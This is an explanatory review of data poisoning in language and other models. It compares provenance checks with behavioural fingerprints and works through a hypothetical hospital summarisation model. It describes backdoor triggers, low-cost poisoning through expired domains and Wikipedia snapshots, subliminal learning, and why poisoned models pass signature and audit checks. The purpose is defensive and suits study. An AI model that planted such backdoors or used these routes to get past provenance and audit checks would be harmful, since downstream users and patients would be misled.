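# Can behavioural fingerprints reveal data poisoning that provenance checks miss?

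## Training data, poisoning and the two kinds of check

Data poisoning means inserting or altering training data so that a machine-learning model behaves as an attacker wants, or worse than it should. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI from the US standards institute NIST, dates the first known example to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. Poisoning matters more now because most organisations download or commission their models instead of building them from scratch, and often cannot see the data used to train them.

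A provenance check verifies where a model file came from, who signed it and whether anyone has changed it since. A behavioural check runs the model and compares what it does with a stored record of what it did before. A model can pass every part of the provenance check and still have been trained on poisoned data. Whether its behaviour would then reveal the problem depends on what poisoning does to a model, and therefore on how training works.

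### How documents become weights

A language model is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, called weights or parameters. The models in TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on sabotaged models, had up to 9 billion parameters, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Even the largest of these models are small by commercial standards.

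Training sets the weights. The training program feeds the model a passage of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, a word or a piece of one). The program then computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A confident right guess costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. For each weight, the program works out which way a tiny change would lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in that direction. It does this for a batch of B passages at once:

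new weights = old weights − η × (1/B) × [∇ℓ(x₁) + ∇ℓ(x₂) + … + ∇ℓ(x_B)]

Here η is a small step size, and ∇ℓ(x₁) lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss on passage x₁ rises as that weight increases. The program repeats this step many times, each time with new passages.

A single false document enters this process as one term in one of those sums. The program averages that term with the others in the batch and uses the result to adjust all the weights, so every later step starts from slightly different weights. The finished file holds the final weights, with no record of the training documents or of which document changed which weight. If the false document claimed that a dangerous drug was safe, the file has no entry containing that claim. The document's effect, if any, is a small change in the probabilities of some words after some others. Models do memorise certain passages well enough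 to repeat them, but the file doesn't store even those as text.

Malicious code in ordinary software is much easier to locate than sabotage in a model, because it occupies particular lines. An analyst can read those lines, compare two versions of the program to see what somebody added, and delete it. Full retraining changes most of a model's weights, nearly all of them by small amounts and for innocent reasons. Reese and colleagues describe neural networks as essentially black boxes, and they regard cleanly removing a known piece of sabotage without harming the model's normal performance as an unsolved problem. Investigators can trace misbehaviour back to the training samples responsible, a technique Vassilev and colleagues call poison forensics. But somebody must already have noticed the attack, and the investigators need the training set, which the buyer of a model seldom has.

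Training usually comes in stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from a huge amount of text, much of it scraped from the web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion parameters. In fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further for a particular job on a far smaller set of examples. The model is updated in the same way, but each supplier provides a larger share of the data. A thousand documents would be a negligible fraction of a pre-training corpus but a tenth of a fine-tuning set of ten thousand.

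### What counts as poisoning

Poisoned data differs from other bad data in intent, which is hard to infer from a model's behaviour. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cyber security agency, lists low-quality or biased data as a separate risk in its guidance on AI supply chains and notes that it involves no intentional attack. In TrojAI, test teams built models with and without hidden sabotage, and research teams tried to tell them apart. False alarms were a problem throughout the programme, and Reese and colleagues report that many were plain misclassification errors. They also found "natural trojans", where a model learns an exploitable shortcut from innocent data, such as associating cows with grass because the pictures of cows had grass in them. The distinction between poisoned and bad data is essential to an investigator but may matter less to someone deciding whether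 to install the model, since a flaw can cause harm whether or not anyone planted it.

An attacker can also change the model's weights directly, which Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning. This can produce the same misbehaviour as poisoned data, but it requires control of the model, whereas poisoning data only requires getting something into the training set. The classification also depends on the observer. If a developer deliberately sabotages a pre-trained model and another company builds on it, Vassilev and colleagues classify that as model poisoning, even though the first developer may have used poisoned data to do it.

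Malicious code in a model file is a separate problem. Some model file formats can carry executable code along with the weights, and that code runs when a user loads the file. The Australian Signals Directorate also describes malware that attackers split into segments, hide in the weights themselves and reassemble later. Both attacks target the computer, and the model may still answer normally. The remedies are mostly ordinary security measures, such as scanners and file formats that cannot execute code.

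### Backdoors, triggers and access

Poisoned data can make a model worse at everything, or wrong about a few chosen things. Poisoning is *subtle* when it leaves the model's ordinary test scores within their normal variation. A stealthier kind of poisoning plants a *backdoor*, which is learned behaviour that appears only when a particular condition is met. The *trigger* is the word, pattern or situation that meets the condition. Much of the literature, including TrojAI, uses "trojan" to mean a backdoor.

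The first backdoors of this sort, in 2017, were in image classifiers. The attackers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class they chose, and the classifier learned to associate the patch with that class. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) recounts similar experiments with text, in which crafted examples in a fine-tuning set made a language model give a predefined response whenever a certain phrase appeared in the input. An attacker wants high *clean accuracy*, which is how often the model behaves correctly on inputs without the trigger, and a high *attack success rate*, which is how often the intended misbehaviour appears when the trigger is present. Vassilev and colleagues add that the trigger must be rare in normal use, or users would stumble on it and become suspicious.

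How much a tester can find out depends on their access to the model. With *black-box* access, the tester sees only the inputs and outputs, as with a model on somebody else's server. With *white-box* access, the tester can also examine the model's weights and internal activity. Vassilev and colleagues define these terms for attackers, and they assume that a white-box attacker also knows the training data, which a tester with the weights usually doesn't. TrojAI treated the tester's situation as the normal one, in which somebody else has trained the model and the buyer has to judge it without access to the training data.

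### Provenance checks and behavioural fingerprints

In a *provenance check*, the recipient verifies that an artefact is the declared one and came from the declared source. The recipient uses hashes (short values computed from a file that in practice change whenever the file does), digital signatures, and signed records of how the model was made. The artefact is usually more than one file. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a non-profit organisation for software security, notes that a model also needs its vocabulary, its configuration and the code that runs it, and that changing any of these can change what the model does. The check does not require running the model, and its result is close to a plain yes or no.

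A *behavioural fingerprint* is a stored record of how a model behaves under fixed conditions. It includes the answers to a set of fixed test inputs, or *probes*, and perhaps also how fast the model responded, how much memory it used and how often it refused. The tester later repeats the measurements and looks for differences, to check that the model acts as recorded. The earlier record may come from the same model or from a *reference model*, a version that the tester believes to be clean. OWASP also uses "fingerprint" for a value computed from the weights, but that value identifies a file and so belongs with provenance. The Australian guidance comes closest to behavioural fingerprinting in a short recommendation to test live models periodically against expected or historical results. It does not specify which inputs to use or how large a difference should count.

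### A hospital and a signed model

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise clinical notes and extract medication lists from patient records. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* mentions both as things clinical researchers already do with such models. A software company fine-tunes a general-purpose model on example notes and summaries from an outside contractor. It signs the finished files and publishes them with a record that names the original model, the contractor and the date of training. The hospital downloads the files and installs them on its own servers. It therefore has the weights, and white-box access in principle, but not the contractor's data. Its staff will mostly judge the model by its output.

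In **Case A**, somebody with access to the download server replaces the model's weights after the company signs the files. The contractor's data are sound, and the company has trained the model properly. The substitute might be a different model or the genuine one with a few deliberate edits.

**Case B: poisoned data shift the model's ordinary answers.** The contractor's examples include many deliberately planted summaries that leave out warnings about drug interactions. The company notices nothing, trains on the whole set and signs the result in good faith. The installed model drops such warnings more often than it should, for any patient and on any day, in summaries that otherwise read normally. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025) simulated a similar attack at an earlier stage by planting false medical information in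 a popular general training dataset. They found that even a small amount could produce a harmful model.

**Case C: poisoned data plant a backdoor.** The contractor's examples are correct except for a few in which the note contains an odd but harmless-looking phrase and the summary omits the patient's allergies. The company again trains and signs in good faith. The installed model summarises ordinary notes as well as a clean model would, but it omits the allergies when a note contains the phrase, which only the attacker knows.

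*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor attack on four clinical models fine-tuned on a public set of hospital records to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. The attack relied on a specially designed loss function, so the attacker had to control the training, which the hospital's contractor does not. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) comes closer to case C, because its attacker is a third-party data provider who contributes a small fraction of the fine-tuning set and does not control the training or the inputs the finished model receives.

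That last restriction makes the attack harder in practice, because the attacker still has to get the trigger to the model. Vassilev and colleagues say that backdoor attacks require control of inputs as well as training data. In the hospital, a referral letter from outside could contain the phrase. The trigger in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* is an emotional writing style, which ordinary users could supply without knowing that a trigger exists.

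## What hashes, signatures and provenance records establish

The hospital's provenance check has several steps, and at each one the hospital relies on a different party.

### Hashes and signatures

The simplest step is to hash the weights, for example with SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if the hospital hashes its copy and gets the value the company published, its copy is identical to the company's. But the hospital has to trust whoever supplied the published value. If that value sits on the same server as the weights, an attacker who replaces the weights can replace the value too.

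Digital signatures deal with this problem. The company signs with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends signing a manifest that lists the hash of every file in the model. If the signature covered only the weights, an attacker could swap the vocabulary or the configuration undetected. The hospital verifies the signature on the manifest, hashes each file on its own disk and compares the results with the list. The model passes only if every file matches. CoSAI recommends the OpenSSF Model Signing format, from the Open Source Security Foundation. NVIDIA has used it since March 2025 to sign every NVIDIA model it publishes in its catalogue.

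A valid signature proves that somebody with the company's key signed these exact files. The hospital no longer has to trust the download server, but it still has to trust the company to guard its key and sign the right files. Anyone who steals a long-lived key can sign whatever they like. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, reduces that risk by using short-lived certificates, but users then depend on Sigstore to verify who requested them. An insider could also alter the model between training and signing, so CoSAI advises developers to sign as early as possible and sees value in signing again at publication.

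### Records of how the model was made

A signature can cover statements as well as files. CoSAI distinguishes claims about a model's hash, about the process and inputs used to make it, and about its properties, such as a benchmark score. Each claim is qualified "as attested by identity A". The signature proves that A made the claim about this model and that nobody has edited the claim since. Whether the claim is true depends on A's honesty and on how much A knew. CoSAI leaves recipients to decide whom to believe, and to trust A less if a claim turns out to be false.

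Software developers already sign claims like these about how they build programs. The in-toto framework produces a signed record of each step in a process, and the SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework focuses on the integrity of the build. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose extending the practice to language models. Their signed record would cover the versions and hashes of the datasets, the training scripts, the software environment, the training settings and the hash of the finished weights. An automated gate would then admit, quarantine or block each model according to the evidence that came with it. Their position paper reports no results, and they concede that integrity checks alone cannot rule out a backdoor.

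Claims about training are also harder to verify than claims about ordinary software. A sceptic can check a program that has a reproducible build by compiling the source code again and comparing hashes. Training the same model twice on the same data usually gives slightly different weights, so the hashes won't usually match. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, conclude that a matching hash is no evidence that the attested procedure produced the weights. The recipient has to trust the signer's account of how the model was trained.

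An AI bill of materials is a structured document that lists a model's datasets, base model, settings and software. If the developer writes it by hand, recipients again have to trust the developer. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that gives the job to a third party. The developer uploads a dataset, a model and some settings to a training platform, which runs the training, hashes all the inputs and outputs, and signs the resulting document. Recipients then have to trust the platform's operator instead of the developer. Producing the document took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The guarantee depends on keeping developers' own code off the platform. So far the platform handles only simple classification and regression jobs, so the hospital's supplier could not use it to train a language model.

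A bill of materials normally identifies a dataset by its hash, which matches only when the two copies are identical. Trail of Bits' *Datasig*, a prototype from a software security firm, estimates how much two datasets overlap. It hashes every record and then summarises the resulting set of values with a technique called MinHash. Imagine putting all possible hash values in a random order and noting which of dataset A's values comes first, then doing the same for dataset B with the same order. The two first values agree with probability

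J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of records the datasets share, divided by the number of distinct records in the two together. Datasig repeats this with 400 different orders and uses the share of agreements as its estimate of J. Trail of Bits puts the error at about 5 percentage points. When the firm compared a standard collection of handwritten digits with half of itself, the estimate was 52.5% and the true figure 50%.

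Investigators can compare these fingerprints without exchanging the data, which would matter for patient records, for example. But they have to trust that whoever computed a fingerprint used the data that went into the model. The method is also poor at detecting small amounts of poison. If somebody alters 1,000 records in a dataset of a million, J falls only to 0.998, and there is a 45% chance that all 400 values still agree (0.998⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45). An ordinary hash of the dataset would reveal the change, provided that somebody had hashed the dataset before the alteration.

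### Why a poisoned model passes

The case against relying on provenance alone is short:

1. A matching hash or signature shows that an artefact is identical to the one somebody recorded. It carries no information about whether that artefact is any good.
2. If the poison entered before anyone made the record, the record describes the poisoned artefact, and describes it truthfully.
3. A provenance check compares the artefact with its record, and the signer with a list of trusted signers.
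4. So the poisoned artefact passes.

People who build signing and provenance systems acknowledge that these checks can miss poisoned data. CoSAI notes that signing does not inherently guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, because those depend on the training process and the data. Vandendriessche and colleagues write that poisoned but valid datasets "will evade detection" on their platform because it does not check data for quality or intent.

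A signed record may also contain claims about quality, such as a test score, which help against crude poisoning. But subtle poisoning by definition leaves the ordinary scores within their normal range, so the developer can sign an accurate score for a poisoned model. A behavioural record taken from a model that was already poisoned has the same problem. A recipient could also follow CoSAI's suggestion and reject any model that learned from untrusted sources. This protects against data of unknown origin, but the contractor in cases B and C was a supplier the company trusted.

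The second premise depends on timing. Whether it holds varies with where the poison gets in.

### Web pages

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user has to download the images. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that some of the addresses are on expired domains. Anyone who buys such a domain controls what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. The attack changed the model's classification of a chosen image in 60% of attempts.

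Hashes stop attacks that replace an image after a dataset's maintainers have indexed it. The maintainers publish a hash of each original image, and the downloading program discards any image that no longer matches. Carlini and colleagues report that six datasets now come with such hashes. The check also discards harmless images, because even resizing a picture changes its hash. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched. Strict checking would discard the other 1.8 million, most of them presumably harmless. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes to an image, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that still matches the original's perceptual hash.

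Hashes don't protect against content that was already poisoned when the maintainers captured it. Many language models learn from the snapshots that Wikipedia regularly publishes of its articles. The snapshot program copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could have made a false edit shortly before the program reached the page. Volunteers revert a lot of vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot would keep the edit even after they had removed it from the live site. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits, without making any of their own, that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way. They acknowledge that bans and limits on editing would probably have kept the real figure lower.

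Everyone who downloads that snapshot gets the same file with the same correct hash. Carlini and colleagues propose remedies that apply before the file is hashed. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or delay releasing a snapshot so that trusted moderators' corrections can be added to it. They estimate that extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that moderators revert in time from 50% to 90%. This protection depends on people reading the articles, so an edit that looks valid to a human reader could still get through.

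### Contractors, other models and fine-tuning services

Poison introduced at a labelling contractor is in the dataset from the start. The company in cases B and C could require its contractor to sign every delivery, and even to record which annotator wrote which summary. The signatures would prove that nobody had altered the examples in transit, but they would verify for planted summaries as well as genuine ones.

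Developers also train models on text that other models have generated. A provenance record can identify the generating model by name and hash, but this does not show what that model was trained on. Tracing that would require a record for the generating model too, and for any model that generated data for it. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto cannot represent this lineage, since an AI model may have many parent models spread across several organisations.

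A fine-tuning service trains a model on a customer's data. If the service adds poisoned examples and leaves them out of the record, the record is false and the second premise no longer holds. The check still passes, because a signature verifies whether or not the signed statement is true. A training platform like the one Vandendriessche and colleagues built would make the record harder to falsify, provided the service did not run the platform. Some services keep the weights and only let the customer query the model. The customer then has no file to hash, and Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the provider can change the model unilaterally.

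### The published file, and tracing bad data afterwards

In case A, the attacker replaces the weights after the company has signed them. The hash of the new weights does not match the one recorded before the tampering, so the hospital refuses to install the model. The hospital can make this check without running the model or knowing anything about the attack, and even a very small edit to the weights would change the hash. Behavioural tests cannot detect edits this reliably, because an edit may affect only inputs that nobody tries.

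Provenance records also help after someone finds bad data by other means. Suppose an auditor discovers the contractor's false summaries a year later. If each supplier's record gives the hash of its training data, every customer can quickly check whether their model was trained on those summaries. Datasig might help to find models trained on part of the same data, which an ordinary hash of the whole dataset would miss.

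Without such records, it can be hard to find every system that depends on a contaminated dataset. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train the popular image generator Stable Diffusion. Many other systems were derived from Stable Diffusion, and Cesarano and Monperrus write that nobody could list them all.

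### Auditing the contents of a dataset

Checking the hash and the signer does not examine what is in the data. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested a check that examines the content on AI research agents, which look for data online and analyse it with little supervision. Their evidence applies to training data only by analogy, because the agents retrieved poisoned tables for analysis and nobody trained a model on them.

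The experimenters took real datasets on five subjects, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and falsified them to support a chosen conclusion. They added misleading documentation and placed the results in private repositories that looked public to the agents. Three commercial agents then received research questions that did not mention any dataset. In the audited runs, an agent had to perform five checks on the data it found:

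- whether credible publications cited the dataset
- whether downloads, stars and similar markers suggested that people trusted it
- whether simple statistics showed anything odd
- whether it agreed with other datasets on the same subject
- whether somebody might have manipulated it deliberately

| Outcome, as a share of 150 runs | No audit | With audit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent used the poisoned dataset | 86.0% | 40.0% |
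| False results reached the agent's findings, with or without caveats | 77.3% | 8.7% |
| Agent at least partly detected the problem | 8.0% | 77.3% |

With the audit, none of the 150 runs ended with an agent reporting the false results without a caveat, though that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. The audit also wrongly advised against three genuine datasets, which Gyevnár and colleagues count as a false-positive rate of 2.0%.

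Disagreement with related datasets was the strongest sign of poisoning, followed by statistical anomalies such as impossible values. Both would be harder to find in the hospital's case. In case B, the software company might notice that warnings about drug interactions were strangely rare if it had another supplier's summaries to compare with the contractor's. In case C, only a few summaries are wrong and each looks like an ordinary oversight, so an audit that compares averages would probably miss them. An attacker who knew about the audit could also prepare for it. Gyevnár and colleagues note that some platforms count a dataset owner's own downloads, so even popularity markers are easy to inflate.

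### Proving which data a model learned from

An audit is useful only if the auditor has the right dataset. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried to verify a developer's account of what went into a model. The developer gives an auditor the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Repeating the whole run would take too much compute to do often, so the researchers looked for a test that needs less.

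They found that a model does unusually well on passages it has just seen. For a passage d and weights W, they define

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out passages − loss on d

If the developer's account is honest, M tends to jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d, and then gradually declines. An auditor can look for the jump in a 1% sample of the data. Together with the other new checks, this takes about 1.3% of the computation used for the original training. Where something looks wrong, the auditor reruns that segment of the training and compares the weights.

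Choi and colleagues also derive the starting weights and the order of the training data from a hash of the dataset. Changing one bit of the dataset would give a completely different order, so a dishonest developer cannot easily finish training and then invent another dataset that fits the checkpoints.

The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and others examined published checkpoints of models with up to a billion. The tests detected invented checkpoints, records spliced together from two training runs, and cases where a developer had skipped some of the declared data, even when only 5% was missing. Secretly added data is harder to find, because the auditor cannot test the model on undisclosed passages. Rerunning a segment of training reveals the addition only if the auditor chooses the right segment.

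These savings make verification less sensitive. Choi and colleagues say that an efficient verifier will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few items, and that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. But in experiments described in the next section, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pre-training.

A more sensitive version of the method would still miss the poisoning in cases B and C, because the method tests whether the developer told the truth about the data, and in both cases the company did. An auditor would confirm that the model learned from the contractor's examples, including the poisoned ones. The method could help most against a dishonest fine-tuning service that had added enough data to be noticeable. It would also assure a dataset auditor that the supplier had not handed over a cleaner dataset than the one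 it used.

### Demonstrations and real incidents

The examples of poisoning described so far are demonstrations. Carlini and colleagues bought lapsed domains but served error messages instead of poisoned images. Gyevnár and colleagues kept their falsified datasets in private repositories, and Alber and colleagues simulated their attack on medical models.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had actually used lapsed domains to poison a dataset. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In one dataset they found a single such domain, which belonged to a domain squatter showing advertisements. They found none in the other, LAION-400M, using copies from 2021 and 2022.

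The incidents that Cesarano and Monperrus recount involve other kinds of harm. In February 2024, researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that ran malicious code when a user loaded them. In early 2026, attackers published a compromised release of LiteLLM, a software library for working with language models, that stole passwords and keys. The abuse images in LAION-5B were bad data, but Cesarano and Monperrus do not present them as an attempt to change a model's behaviour. In July 2026, Gyevnár and colleagues wrote that their own attack scenario had not yet been observed.

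None of these works documents a confirmed case of poisoned training data with valid provenance, but this is far from showing that there has been none by late 2026. The search by Carlini and colleagues is several years old and covered one kind of attack on two datasets. Cesarano and Monperrus chose their incidents to illustrate an argument about supply chains. A successful attack of this kind would also be hard to discover, since the files would pass every check.

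## How poisoned models behave on ordinary inputs

The models in cases B and C pass every provenance check, so the hospital would have to run them to find anything wrong. The results would depend on how the poisoning affects the model's answers to inputs that contain no trigger. Poisoning can make a model worse at everything, shift its answers to many different questions, or make it wrong about a single topic. A backdoor may leave the model's answers unchanged until its trigger appears. Some backdoors respond to the trigger only after a customer has adapted the model to a new task.

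### General degradation

Heavy poisoning damages the whole model, and almost any test would reveal the damage. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier only on pictures that carried their trigger. The attack then worked every time, but the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object, fell from about 70% to under 4%. When they mixed in clean pictures, accuracy recovered to about 66% and the attack still worked in 98.8% of attempts. An attacker can therefore avoid most of the damage and keep the attack almost as reliable.

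Smaller declines are harder to interpret, because ordinary training causes them too. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, continued the training of a 9-billion-parameter language model on documents that gave some countries the wrong capital. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the model then scored 4.39 percentage points below the original. But they had also trained a second copy on the same documents with the correct capitals, so they could split the decline in two:

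poisoned − original = (truthful − original) + (poisoned − truthful)

−4.39 = −4.08 − 0.31

The extra training itself caused the 4.08-point loss, as it tends to make models forget some of what they knew. Models trained on the false documents and the true ones differed by only 0.31 points, and the 95% confidence interval for that difference includes zero. In a second experiment, on the spleen, the loss was 8.01 points, of which the poison similarly accounted for only 0.21. Both poisoned models lost at least ten points on abstract algebra, which is unrelated to capitals or the spleen.

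A poisoned model can score better than one fine-tuned on clean data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. On 100 easy school science questions, the original model got 95% right, the poisoned model 75%, and a model fine-tuned without poison 50%. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the drop to format, since the fine-tuning examples had free-form answers and the models became worse at answering multiple-choice questions with a letter. They suspect that the poisoned model kept more of its ability because its training data were more varied.

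The original model refused 6% of 100 harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, the clean fine-tuned model refused 29% and the poisoned model refused 39%. With only 100 questions and one model of each kind, the gap between 29% and 39% could easily be chance. Most of the rise came from fine-tuning. A tester who could compare the poisoned model only with the original would have seen lower scores and more refusals, but could not have told from either that somebody had poisoned the data.

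### A shift across many answers

Poisoning can change what a model tends to say without affecting its benchmark scores. In the best-known example, a simulated attack, Alber and colleagues planted AI-generated medical misinformation in the Pile, a training dataset. According to NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data led to a significantly greater risk of medical harm. Unexpectedly for the team, the most popular open benchmarks for medical language models did not reveal which models were poisoned.

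One likely reason is that such benchmarks mostly use multiple-choice questions with one correct answer. A model can still pick the right option in an exam while giving more bad advice in free text, where no list of options limits what it can mention or leave out. In case B, the hospital's model could pass a pharmacology exam and still omit drug interactions from its summaries. To notice the omissions, the hospital would have to read the summaries, or at least count how many mention an interaction when the notes call for one.

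Anyone who checks the content of the answers can see the errors. The same team built a program that compares a model's medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between drugs, diseases and treatments. In a simulation, it flagged 91.9% of the malicious content that poisoned models produced. This figure doesn't account for false alarms, which would matter a great deal if most of the answers were sound. The program checks every live answer instead of a fixed set of test questions, so it can catch errors that nobody thought to test for.

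In Alber's experiment, a doctor reading the poisoned articles could have seen that they were false. Sometimes the data look harmless and only the model's behaviour changes. Cloud, Le and colleagues called this *subliminal learning* in 2025. They gave one model a preference, such as a liking for owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a second model on them. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal more often than before, although the researchers had filtered the data to leave only plain number sequences with no reference to animals.

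The effect depended on the two models starting from the same base model, or very similar ones. This suggests that the numbers carried traces of the first model's weights rather than a coded message about owls. When the second model learns to imitate the first model's output, its weights move towards the first model's, and it picks up other habits too. Such a dataset would pass an audit of its contents, and a provenance record would at most show which model generated it.

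Subliminal learning is the clearest case in which a behavioural test could catch what both provenance checks and reading the data miss. The changed preference shows up in answers to a plain question, without any trigger. But the tester has to ask about the right subject, and few people would think to ask a clinical model about its favourite animal. A test for this kind of change would therefore have to cover subjects well outside the model's job.

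### Errors on one topic or class

An attacker can target one subject and leave the model's other behaviour alone. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2025), the investor and technologist Harrison Dahme poisoned a small neural network that identifies vehicles by their sound. Dahme used about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne and relabelled 48 truck recordings, 0.5% of the dataset, as cars. The resulting classifier mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars, averaged over three training runs. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as the clean classifier's.

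The arithmetic behind this is simple. Overall accuracy is an average of the accuracy on each class, weighted by how common the class is. If β is the share of test recordings that are trucks, and the classifier changes only on trucks, then

change in overall accuracy = β × change in accuracy on trucks

Trucks make up 2.7% of the recordings, so overall accuracy would fall by only 2.7 percentage points even if the classifier went from recognising every truck to recognising none. An attack that also reduced accuracy on other classes could lower it further. Cars make up 84.4% of the recordings, so a program that always answered "car" would score about 84%, only three points below the real classifier.

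It is still odd that overall accuracy did not change. If the clean classifier had recognised nearly every truck, the attack should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. Either the clean classifier was already poor at recognising trucks, or the poisoned one improved on something else. Dahme does not report the clean classifier's accuracy on trucks, so the attack may have done less damage than the 95.7% suggests. The network was also small and had only about 182 truck recordings to learn from, but the arithmetic applies to a model of any size. Scoring each class separately is an easy remedy, and Dahme lists it as a check that would expose the relabelling.

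Dahme also tried to turn the attack into a backdoor by adding a small patch to the poisoned spectrograms, the images of sound that the network learns from. The classifier was supposed to misread only trucks that had the patch, but it misread 94.9% of trucks with the patch and the same share without it. The 48 poisoned examples were about a quarter of all the trucks in the training data, and the network apparently had too few unpoisoned examples left to learn what a truck sounds like. Testing the classifier on ordinary truck recordings could therefore reveal the error.

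In language models, the equivalent of a class is a fact or a subject. Tian and Rizoiu gave eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, 1,000 false statements about the capital of each chosen country. The models then assigned a higher probability to the false capital than to the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases. Direct questions would expose this kind of poisoning almost every time, as long as the test included the affected countries.

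Tian and Rizoiu also used the models' knowledge in a guessing game, where a correct result is weaker evidence than a wrong one. A board shows eight city cards, each with a different seven-digit binary code. For each digit, the model says whether the country's capital is one of the four cities with a 1 in that position. A fixed rule then picks the card whose code is closest to the model's seven answers. Any two codes differ in four places, so one wrong answer cannot change the result. The false capital beats the true one only if the model's answers match its code on at least three of the four digits where the two codes differ, or on two if a tie-break favours it.

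Training on the poisoned data raised the share of boards on which the rule picked the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The models almost always preferred the wrong answer on direct questions but acted on it much less often. The rise in false-capital picks doesn't account for all of the damage. For Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, accuracy in the game fell by 26.4 points, from 88.1% to 61.7%, while picks of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. When some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the closest card may be a third city that the poisoned data never gave as that country's capital.

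Poisoning can also affect decisions about facts that a model still gets right. With 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000, the two smallest models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards where the choice switched from the true capital to the false one in the smallest model, and 12 of 18 in the next smallest. Two copies trained on true statements with different random seeds differed in this way on an average of only 3 boards for the smallest model and 1.5 for the next smallest.

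The probabilities explain how this can happen. Among the facts the smallest model still got right, the typical gap in log-probability between the true and false answers shrank from 18.4 nats per token to 0.15. The true capital went from being tens of millions of times as likely as the false one, per token, to about 1.2 times as likely. A test that records only right or wrong answers would have missed this huge change. Detecting it requires a test that records the probabilities, which is possible only if the model's operator exposes them.

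The choice of question matters even more when the misinformation is a story. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, police in New South Wales took various kinds of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts falsely claimed that the police had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Tian and Rizoiu trained one set of models on 100 passages containing the false claim, another on corrected versions and a third on neutral text. They asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

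| Training text | Answers that asserted arson arrests |
|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson, and they produced 13 of the 15 false claims. The count varied between the three training runs, which gave 5, 2 and 8 false claims out of 12. Models often repeated the story about arrests without the inflated number. In a further experiment, the misleading wording produced claims of arrests even when the training text gave the correct count of 24. A probe limited to the number of people the police had charged could therefore miss a model that still repeated the story.

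### Backdoors that wait for a trigger

A well-made backdoor avoids all of these traces. In the largest experiments so far on planting backdoors during pre-training, Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and they ran each version three times.

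Each poisoned document began like an ordinary text, continued with the trigger and ended in gibberish. The aim was to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. To test this, the researchers compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token, so it rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly garbled.

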